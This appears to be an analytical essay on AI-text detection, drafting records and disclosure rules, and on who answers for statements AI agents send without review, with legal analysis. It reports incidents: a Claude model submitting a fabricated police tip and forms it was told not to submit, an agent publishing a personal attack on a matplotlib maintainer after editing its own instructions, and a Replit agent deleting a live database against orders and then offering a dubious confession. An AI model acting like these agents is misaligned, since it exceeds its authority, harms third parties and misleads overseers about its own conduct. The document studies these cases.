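The best commercial detectors raise far fewer false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that Pangram 3.3 had already reduced false alarms on non-native English. A detector with a low average rate of false alarms can still have a higher rate for a small group. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers on texts under 300 words. The same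 study mentions anecdotal evidence that readers and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

A detector's false alarm rate also depends on which labels count as alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but false alarms became more common, and much more common for Pangram, when the researchers also counted "mixed", the label most co-written texts ought to get.

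### What a flag means when AI text is rare

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. People who receive a flagged text want to know how likely it is that a model wrote it, which also depends on how common AI text is. As an invented example, suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and an editor runs it on 10,000 texts.

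| Share of texts that are AI-written | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flagged texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 83% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 48% |

In the second row, the editor who accuses every flagged writer is wrong slightly more often than right, although the detector is the same. If the texts in that row came from a group for which the detector's false-alarm rate is 10%, it would flag 980 human texts, and only about 16% of flagged texts would be AI-written. With a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000, like Pangram's on the human abstracts, it would flag about two human texts, and about 99% of flagged texts would be AI-written.

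AI text was fairly common in the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. Pangram gave 273 of 969 submissions a score of 100%. NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false-alarm rate below 0.1%, and at that rate false alarms would explain about one of the 273. But the track allowed authors to use AI for copy-editing, so it matters most how often Pangram flags papers that a model only copy-edited, and the evidence on that conflicts. The organisers reduced that risk by using windows of about 100 words, after which the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

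### What a correct detection settles

In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", according to Rajendhran and colleagues. Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended him. Gigot thought the test for an op-ed was whether the author came up with the argument, and he had no doubt that Druckenmiller was sincere.

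IdeaLens gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed also came from AI. Its makers warn that this isn't direct evidence of how he worked. If the estimate is right, it counts against the claim that the argument was original, but not against the claim that the opinion was genuine, because people can sincerely hold views they got from a chatbot, just as they can hold views they got from a newspaper. Druckenmiller published the piece under his name and stood by it, so he asserted what it says no matter who composed it.

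The text of the incident report is identical whether the manager abandons the draft, reads and sends it, sends it unread or leaves an AI agent to send it. Any detector would therefore give it the same score in all four cases, and a correct score would only confirm that a model wrote it.

### What drafting records log and miss

A drafting record is a log of who typed, generated, accepted or edited each part of a text. For example, Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and Grammarly's Authorship tool distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-generated passages. Unlike a detector, a drafting record can provide evidence of whether someone adopted a text, as well as who composed it. If the log shows that the manager sent the draft a minute after it appeared, the manager probably didn't read it closely. A manager who spent ten minutes on it and changed a word in the sentence about the brakes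 would find it hard to claim not to have seen that sentence.

The most obvious gap in a drafting log is that a writer can retype a chatbot's answer from a phone, and the log will show a person typing every letter. People usually copy more steadily than they compose, with fewer long pauses and deletions. But someone who has planned a paragraph carefully may also type it steadily, and a cheat can add pauses and mistakes. The log also can't show which ideas the writer took from a model and reworded, or whether the writer understood what was on the screen.

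NeurIPS asked for drafts that showed how a paper's content had changed, rather than keystroke records. It identified 123 suspicious papers and let their authors submit a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI's edits had added no new substantive content. Comparing drafts in this way would immediately expose the sentence about the brakes, and California's rule that police keep the first AI draft serves a similar purpose. However, the track's original policy had asked authors only to state how they used AI, not to keep old versions, so an author who had followed the rules might have had no earlier drafts to submit.

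### Who introduced an intention

A log of words can also leave out where the purpose behind them came from. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems for tasks such as writing, coding and design. It defines "intent" as what the system takes the user to want, because a description of a system can't reveal what its users had in mind. It classifies each intent by six properties, including provenance, or who determined the intent.

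An intent is user-authored if the user alone determines it, even if the system then writes all the text. It is system-authored if the system acts on its own inference, as when a smartwatch program detects a skipped step in a routine and intervenes. It is co-authored if both contribute. Most intents in the review were co-authored, often because the user picked from options the system offered, and different options might have led the user to want something else.

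Co-authorship also commonly arises through "autonomous completion", in which the system fills in something the user left open, sometimes without the user noticing. The worn brakes in the incident report are an example.

Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom recorded who contributed what to a co-authored intent. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks which party filled in each part. The researchers warn that without such records people may develop "induced" intents, which are system suggestions they come to mistake for their own ideas. The systems also almost never distinguished a firm intention from a passing wish. A user who types "maybe we should threaten to sue" may therefore get a threatening letter that doesn't show how tentative the idea was.

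The review covers systems from research conferences, so commercial products may differ. Better drafting records still wouldn't reveal a user's state of mind, but they could show that "cause: worn brakes" first appeared in the system's output.

### Rules for journals, conferences and platforms

Publishers and platforms can limit who composes a text, require writers to disclose how they produced it, or hold someone responsible for it however it was produced. Academic publishers mostly combine the last two. ICMJE (2026), the committee of editors whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January. According to Journal Metrics, the section bars journals from listing AI tools as authors and requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper.

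The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises publishers, took a similar position in 2023. As EDP Sciences summarises it, an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work or declare a conflict of interest. arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced the same year that authors should report significant use of text generators and that each author is responsible for the whole paper.

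Few authors disclose any use of AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) describes two studies in which 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed it when submitting to medical journals in the JAMA Network and BMJ groups. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models had altered at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The figures cover different journals and periods, but the gap suggests that many authors either hide their use of AI or think that using it to correct grammar doesn't count.

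ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, for its 2027 conference, requires every paper to have a section on AI use. Authors must disclose whether a model proposed hypotheses, helped with proofs or interpreted results, but the policy only recommends disclosing that it drafted parts of the paper. ICLR's organisers evidently care more about who supplied the ideas than about who wrote the sentences. They treat a substantial falsehood from a model as the authors' own ethics violation. An earlier version of the rules required a human author "for accountability" even if a model had produced all the research.

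In 2026, NeurIPS's position-paper track required people to write the papers themselves, with AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. It rejected 178 submissions under this rule, 18.4% of the total. Of these, 22 had AI-detector scores that would otherwise have been too low for rejection, but were rejected because their authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it.

NeurIPS argues that when a paper is recognisably AI-written, reviewers can't know whether its authors checked every line and supplied every idea, so reviewers end up doing the checking. The conference is therefore using how a paper was written to judge whether its authors can answer for its contents. This is a reasonable shortcut when reviewers are scarce, but an imperfect one, since people also write careless papers without AI. The organisers admit that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly are often indistinguishable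 from those who use it irresponsibly, and they decided that the responsible authors should bear the burden.

Reviewers may be less careful than authors. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis that classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires reviewers who use a model to submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. This is more useful than a declaration of AI use alone, because the original assessment shows what the reviewer thought before the model contributed.

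Since August 2025, administrators of English Wikipedia have been able to delete a page without the usual discussion if it contains clear signs that nobody checked a model's output, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. The rule addresses missing review more than composition, since a careful editor would have removed those signs. Social platforms have concentrated on pictures and sound. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has required users since 2024 to label realistic AI-generated video and audio, but not written posts.

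| Venue | What the rule regulates | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Disclosure and answerability | About 3 to 6% of authors disclosed AI use in two studies of medical journals, probably well below actual use |
| COPE | Disclosure and answerability | Unclear, because each publisher applies the advice itself |
| arXiv | Disclosure and answerability | Unclear |
| ICLR, 2027 papers | Disclosure and answerability | Unclear |
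| NeurIPS, 2026 position papers | Composition and disclosure | Rejected 18.4% of submissions and asked for evidence on another 12.7% |
| English Wikipedia | Composition without human review | In a 2024 study, before the deletion rule, detectors flagged over 5% of new articles |
| Meta | Disclosure of realistic video and audio | No duty to disclose AI-written text |

### AI-written survey answers

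Survey researchers ask open questions, such as "Why did you leave your last job?", to learn what people think in their own words, but many respondents now have a model write the answer. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34% of participants from an online research platform reported having used a model for such questions. That figure relies on people admitting it. In a small 2023 experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues instead used the answers and logs of typing and pasting to estimate that 33 to 46% of paid online workers had used a model to summarise a text.

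In a later experiment, the same group estimated the rate at about 30% and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use models and by making them harder to use, for example by blocking copy and paste. Workers can still get around a paste block by retyping the model's answer. Rajendhran and colleagues avoided the problem by having people write the study's 50 stories in person.

Whether an AI-written answer is still the respondent's opinion depends mostly on what the respondent gave the model. Suppose someone types "pay ok but boss never listened, got sick of it" and asks for a proper sentence, and the model writes "I left because my manager consistently ignored my concerns". That is still the person's reason, but it may sound firmer than they feel, as the opinion paragraphs did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. A researcher could count the answer as a complaint about management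 but shouldn't use "consistently" to measure how angry the person was.

If the respondent pastes in only the question, the model has no information about the job. It may write about a lack of opportunities for growth, but it would have been just as likely to do so for somebody who left over pay, so the answer is no evidence of why this person left. A respondent who reads it, finds it true and submits it has adopted it, much as if they had ticked a box marked "agree". That might be enough for a researcher who wants to know which reasons people accept, but not for one who wants to know which reason comes to mind first, because the model suggested the reason.

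Detectors can't reliably separate these two cases, since a model wrote the words in both and the answers are often only a sentence or two long. Asking respondents for rough notes before any polishing would be a better approach. Researchers could also put their questions to several models and treat answers that closely match the models' as doubtful, although such answers can still be true, since some people do leave jobs for lack of opportunities.

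### Orin Kerr's question

*What Do You Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (Kerr, 2026) raises a problem that none of these rules fully solves. Orin Kerr, an American law professor, published an article in 2021 about Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial, based on one lawyer's transcript. He later learned that a second lawyer had made an independent transcript. If the two differed on the arguments about self-incrimination, his article might be wrong, but comparing them by hand would take a long time.

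*What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* describes how Kerr had Claude compare the transcripts, which took about 30 rounds of prompting and produced a 22-page memo. Claude got page numbers wrong, and when Kerr asked for side-by-side images of matching passages, only about a third matched at first. He kept finding errors in spot checks and having Claude correct them. The finished memo concluded that the transcripts differed only in minor ways.

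In April 2026, Kerr asked whether he should publish the memo, and as what. He rejected calling himself its sole author, because "even if I checked it, I didn't write it". Listing Claude as a co-author seemed odd to him, and journals that follow ICMJE or COPE wouldn't allow it. He leaned towards doing the comparison himself if he had time. Otherwise he would post the memo with a clear label saying that AI wrote it, an introduction explaining how it came about, and a front page crediting him with "introduction and prompting". He suggested calling this role "prompter-director".

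His label is honest about how the memo was written, and "director" fairly describes someone who gave 30 rounds of instructions and corrections. But it leaves open whether Kerr vouches for the match between the transcripts or only reports that Claude found one, and readers of his 2021 article need to know which. He would still be responsible for the memo if he gave up credit as an author, because if a reader found two images that didn't correspond, only Kerr could be expected to correct the error. A list of the passages he had checked against the original books would help readers more than any job title.

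## Statements sent by AI agents without human review

In the last version of the depot example, an AI agent emails head office the report containing "we knew the brakes were worn" before any person has seen it. The manager can't have adopted the sentence by reading it and leaving it in. The manager didn't send the report either. On the commitment account, sending it would have made the sentence the manager's own, even if the manager hadn't read it.

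Any case for attributing the email to the manager must therefore rely on what happened before or after it was sent. The manager delegated the job and may have been able to foresee how it would go wrong. The manager may also ratify the email later, which means approving it after learning what it contained.

### The depot email on each basis

The manager asked for incident reports and gave the agent the means to send them, so this email is the kind of message the manager authorised. Head office can fairly treat it as the depot's report and expect the manager to correct it. But the manager assigned the job before the crash, so can't have meant to tell anyone anything about this van. Ludwig's account of spokespersons would let the manager disavow the sentence because it goes beyond the agent's job. Disavowing it would be easier if the email had ended with a note that an AI agent wrote it.

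An invented cause was foreseeable, because language models are known to invent details and accident reports are expected to give a cause. The manager was therefore arguably careless to let the agent send such reports unchecked. The case for carelessness would be much stronger if the agent had already invented causes in two earlier reports. Carelessness could make the manager responsible for harm the email causes, such as head office suspending a mechanic. But it wouldn't make the sentence evidence that anyone knew about the brakes, because a person can foresee that an agent will write something false without believing it.

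Ratification depends on what the manager does next. A manager who finds the email in the "sent" folder and withdraws the third paragraph within the hour has not ratified anything, but one who reads the email and forwards it to the insurer as the depot's account has adopted the sentence about as clearly as if they had signed it. US law generally requires people to know the material facts to ratify something, so a manager who forwarded the email unread could still argue that they had not ratified the third paragraph.

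A reply to a follow-up question can be weaker evidence of what a person knew if an AI agent wrote it. Suppose an agent reports a problem on behalf of a depot manager, head office asks how long the depot had known, and the agent replies "about a week". If the manager had typed that reply, it would be much better evidence than the report. Coming from the agent, it is a second generated text that fits the first, and head office may wrongly take it as confirmation. The manager's silence would mean little too, since the manager may never have seen the question.

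### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a tip about a real unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the task of thinking up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and performing them. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

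The tip described, in the first person, "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer. Like the worn brakes, the phrase is one that texts of this type often include.

Anthropic could have prevented the tip by forbidding submissions, having someone check them, or testing on copies of websites. Its staff found the tip on September 28 while reviewing old test logs, and the company told the police on October 7, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The notification email had gone to the police department's spam folder and never reached investigators. The police called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

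Anthropic publicly took responsibility for the tip. It ended the test and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers other incidents, says that the company notified every government agency involved and that the real-world impact was minimal. Novaknown objects that the impact was minimal only because of a spam filter in Philadelphia. The objection seems fair, since detectives who believed the tip could have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

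Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". If so, nobody intended to mislead the police, since Anthropic's staff didn't know about the tip and the model was completing an exercise. But the police had complained that the fabrication was presented "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide", and that complaint stands even if the purpose was harmless, because the form didn't state the purpose. The explanation may help Anthropic train the next model differently, but it doesn't affect who had to tell the police that the tip was false.

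In another test with stricter instructions, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but on several occasions Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown also mentions that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that the department processed none of them. A company has a better excuse if it forbade submission than if it forgot to, but this does not change what the agency receives.

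### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python programming library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called crabby-rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work unattended. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its post.

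An anonymous operator later came forward. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work, and then sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online.

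The operator could have prevented the post by requiring the agent to get approval before posting, and could have limited the harm by taking the post down. Instead, the agent ran for another six days. According to The Decoder, the operator's apology began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Because the operator stayed anonymous, nobody has taken responsibility for the post at any risk to themselves.

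The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that attributed invented quotations to Shambaugh. The site admitted that an AI tool had made them up, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. The quotations were no more accurate than the agent's post, but a named person had put them forward.

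The agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the account was active at regular intervals, day and night. This is good evidence that software ran the account, but it doesn't do much to show whether the operator ordered the attack, because one short message from the operator would have left the same pattern.

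The operator's denial is weak evidence too, because it comes from an unidentified person with a reason to play down their role. Shambaugh's reproduction of it includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The line appears between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". A reader who found only that line in a search would take this human error for a confession.

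Even the authorship of the agent's instructions is uncertain. A file describing its personality included the description "scientific programming God" and the instruction "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claims not to know when some of the more combative lines appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others. Shared authorship would not excuse the operator much, because the operator chose to run software that could rewrite its own instructions, and the operator could have read the file at any time.

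Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy changes little for the rest of us, since personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. That is mostly true for the person attacked. The degree of autonomy matters more to anyone judging the operator, because ordering the post would show hostility towards Shambaugh, whereas if nobody ordered it, the post shows only that the operator didn't care enough to check what the agent was doing.

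### Chatbots, contracts and California's AB 316

Nickel had imagined an airline denying responsibility for what its ticketing system told customers, and Air Canada more or less did this. In November 2022, its website's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

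Air Canada had set up the chatbot, could have corrected it, and had to pay for its wrong answer. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It didn't need to find that anyone at the airline believed or intended the answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a company whose AI agent emails customers.

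Contract law had dealt with unread messages much earlier. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So if the depot's agent orders twelve sets of brake pads from a supplier's automated shop, the company can't get out of the contract merely because nobody read the order. Other law determines the contract's terms and effects. The drafters mostly had preprogrammed software in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated that agents might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt.

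This works because contract law generally relies on how a reasonable recipient would understand a message, not on what the sender privately meant. Sometimes, though, a court has to decide what someone knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. One side wanted to cancel the trades as an obvious mistake, and its case depended on whether the other side had known about the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what the person who programmed the other side's software had known.

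A programmer can usually work out what fixed rules will do, but a manager can't predict the sentences that a language model will generate. The court's approach still suits the depot email well in one respect, because the landlord would need separate evidence that the manager knew about the brakes, such as a service record or a driver's complaint. The agent's email doesn't provide that evidence, although the agent's order for brake pads can bind the company without it.

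California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that somebody else was at fault. If Shambaugh sued the operator in California, the operator therefore couldn't use the defence that the agent acted on its own. A good lawyer would try to reframe that as an argument that the operator had no reason to expect the harm, which might succeed.

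AB 316 removes an excuse but doesn't create a new duty. A claimant must still prove every element of the underlying claim, including fault where the law requires it, as it usually does in defamation cases. The statute also doesn't help a claimant who doesn't know whom to sue.

### Offences that require intent

Criminal law depends much more on what a particular person knew or wanted. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that one has none. The Philadelphia tip fits the first part of that description, but no person at Anthropic knew that the model was sending it. Whether a model could "know" that it has no information is a version of the question about models' beliefs, and prosecutors couldn't charge the model even if it did.

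Prosecutors can't easily solve this by charging someone with aiding the crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that aiding a crime generally requires intending it to succeed, and that knowing about possible misuse isn't enough. The US Justice Department prosecuted FedEx for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, but dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge doubted that prosecutors could prove the company knew about the illegal drugs and intended their distribution. By contrast, staff at the advertising site Backpage had edited prostitution adverts to get them past moderators, and juries convicted several of its officers. An operator who gives an agent general instructions looks more like FedEx than Backpage.

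Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but US courts usually require that the person believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. "You respond, dont ask me" sounds like an instruction to keep the operator uninformed, but that alone may not be enough. An operator who suspects that an agent is defaming people and stops reading its posts might meet the test, while one who stops because the messages are boring probably wouldn't.

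This creates a loophole for people who do want to cause harm. They can give an agent an aggressive personality and a broad goal, avoid reading its messages, and let it find its own targets. To prove that they wanted harm, prosecutors would have to rely on evidence from the setup, such as the personality file or a series of similar agents. If the operator had ordered the attack outright, the agent would have been a tool, and the ordinary rules on intent would apply.

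### Objective standards and the law of agency

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge the people who design and use them by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done to reduce the risk. They add that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

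Criminal law already does something similar for offences of recklessness and negligence, though recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk. Just Security discusses Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour in their San Francisco apartment building after threatening or attacking people and other dogs about 30 times. A jury convicted her of murder although she hadn't wanted anyone to die. California's Supreme Court later held that such a conviction requires awareness of endangering someone's life. Warnings would matter in the same way for an agent's operator. An operator whose agent has already attacked three maintainers knows it may attack another, whereas the operator in the matplotlib case may have had no earlier attack to learn from.

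A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how such a standard could go wrong. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian there, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. When an AI agent sends email without review, nobody has the backup driver's role. If the law punishes only the person assigned to watch, companies will face less legal risk by assigning no one. An objective standard therefore has to cover the earlier decision to do without a reviewer.

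One objection to objective standards is that they punish people who meant no harm. This is a serious problem when the penalty is prison, but much less so when it is damages, which negligent drivers routinely pay without having meant harm. It is also unclear how much a reasonable operator would review. Reading every email would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but reading none is reckless if the agent writes to the police. A sensible standard would require review of accusations, legal notices and accident reports, but perhaps not of messages confirming a delivery time. A court deciding after the event may be tempted to conclude that any message that caused harm should have been reviewed.

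The alternative is to borrow the rules on principals and agents, under which employers are usually liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work. This fits the depot example, because a company that would be liable for a clerk's report should also be liable for a report by the software that replaced the clerk. Claimants would also not have to prove that the manager supervised the agent badly.

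But "agent" means something different in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American rules, treats computer programs as instruments of their users, because a legal agent has to be a person who can hold rights and duties. An employer's liability also normally depends on a wrong by the employee. If that wrong requires knowledge or carelessness, a court would have to decide whether software can know something or be careless, which leads back to Ayres and Balkin's objective standard.

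Treating software as an employee could also hurt claimants, because its user could escape liability more easily than if the law treated it as an instrument. Employers can escape liability for a worker who goes far outside the job, and principals can disown unauthorised acts if they gave nobody reason to believe the acts were authorised. The matplotlib operator could argue that an agent deployed to fix bugs had no authority to attack anyone, whereas people can't normally argue that their own tool exceeded its authority. The law could avoid this problem by imposing an employer's duties on the user without allowing an employer's defences.

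### When a model confesses

After an incident, people often ask the agent what happened, and its answer may read like a confession. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding company, when the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no changes. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored his instructions, and it called the result a catastrophic failure. It also wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and got it back.

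Part of an AI agent's confession to a mistake can be reliable. The commands it ran are often still in its conversation, so "I deleted the database" may be an accurate summary of a log, which an investigator can check. "I panicked" is a claim about why it ran the command, and the log can't confirm that. People who destroy something by accident often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing is likely to produce that explanation whether or not anything like panic occurred. The user's question also affects the explanation. A furious user who asks "why did you ignore me?" is assuming that the agent ignored them, and models tend to agree with their users.

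Lindsey's experiments showed that a model can also make up a reason for a word it didn't choose. People may still trust a model's account if it accepts blame, because humans rarely confess without a reason.

The most important cause of the deletion at Replit, which the agent's confession left out, was that the agent could reach the live database while it was working on the app. An engineer could have found that cause without asking the agent anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, said that the deletion should never have been possible, and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

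In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the matplotlib agent stated that it had been deployed by "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was its own account, and argued that a boss who objects only after bad behaviour bears less responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand. A lawyer for the operator would be unlikely to rely on this argument, because the main complaint is that the operator failed to urge restraint beforehand. Shambaugh considered the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight. The operator's messages and the earlier versions of the personality file would be far more useful evidence.

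### Identity and delegation records

Shambaugh wants platforms to be required to enforce rules for identifying AI agents and tracing them to the people who run them. Tobin South and colleagues had described one technical approach in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). A user would give an agent a signed digital credential that identifies both of them and states what the agent may do. A website could check the credential before acting on the agent's message.

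In the depot case, such a record might show that on March 3 the manager authorised the agent to draft incident reports but required approval before they were sent. The agent would then have exceeded its authority by sending the email, and the company would have to explain why its software did so. If the record instead showed that the agent could send reports unreviewed, the manager couldn't blame a technical fault. In Philadelphia, the police could have seen immediately from a credential naming Anthropic who the "I" in the text referred to.

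These records work best for organisations that want people to trust their agents. The matplotlib operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. People can also run open-weight models without any provider. Websites could refuse agents without credentials, but an agent can pose as a person. Some operators, such as a whistleblower who uses an agent to publish documents, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A platform could release the operator's name only under a court order.

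A complete log may still leave people disagreeing about who is accountable. In their workshop proposal *Nobody Did This*, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) call this problem "contribution dissolution". They are concerned about teams in which agents rework colleagues' ideas before anyone else sees them. If an agent merges two people's notes into one argument, the log will contain every version, but it can't show whether either person would defend the result. People may not remember who contributed what, either. The proposal cites Zindulka and colleagues, who found that workers often forget whether they or an AI produced something, especially when the two took turns.

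In one planned activity, participants get a report, its drafts and a log of all the agents' interactions, and have to decide who had the central idea and who should answer for the main claim if it is wrong. The organisers expect that the log won't settle these questions. Such a result would be weak evidence, because the organisers create the materials themselves, but the argument doesn't depend on the exercise. The log may not show who had the idea, and who should answer for the claim depends partly on rules, which a more detailed log can't supply if the team never made them.

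Under the proposal, accountability develops when colleagues can see and question one another's judgements. This seems right for credit within a team, but outsiders don't need to see those judgements to hold someone accountable. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt although nobody had watched the chatbot produce its answer, and a newspaper editor answers for articles that other people wrote. A company that lets agents send messages can likewise name a person in advance who must correct them. At the depot, that person would have to withdraw the sentence about the brakes or find out whether it was true, and could do either without knowing why the agent wrote it.
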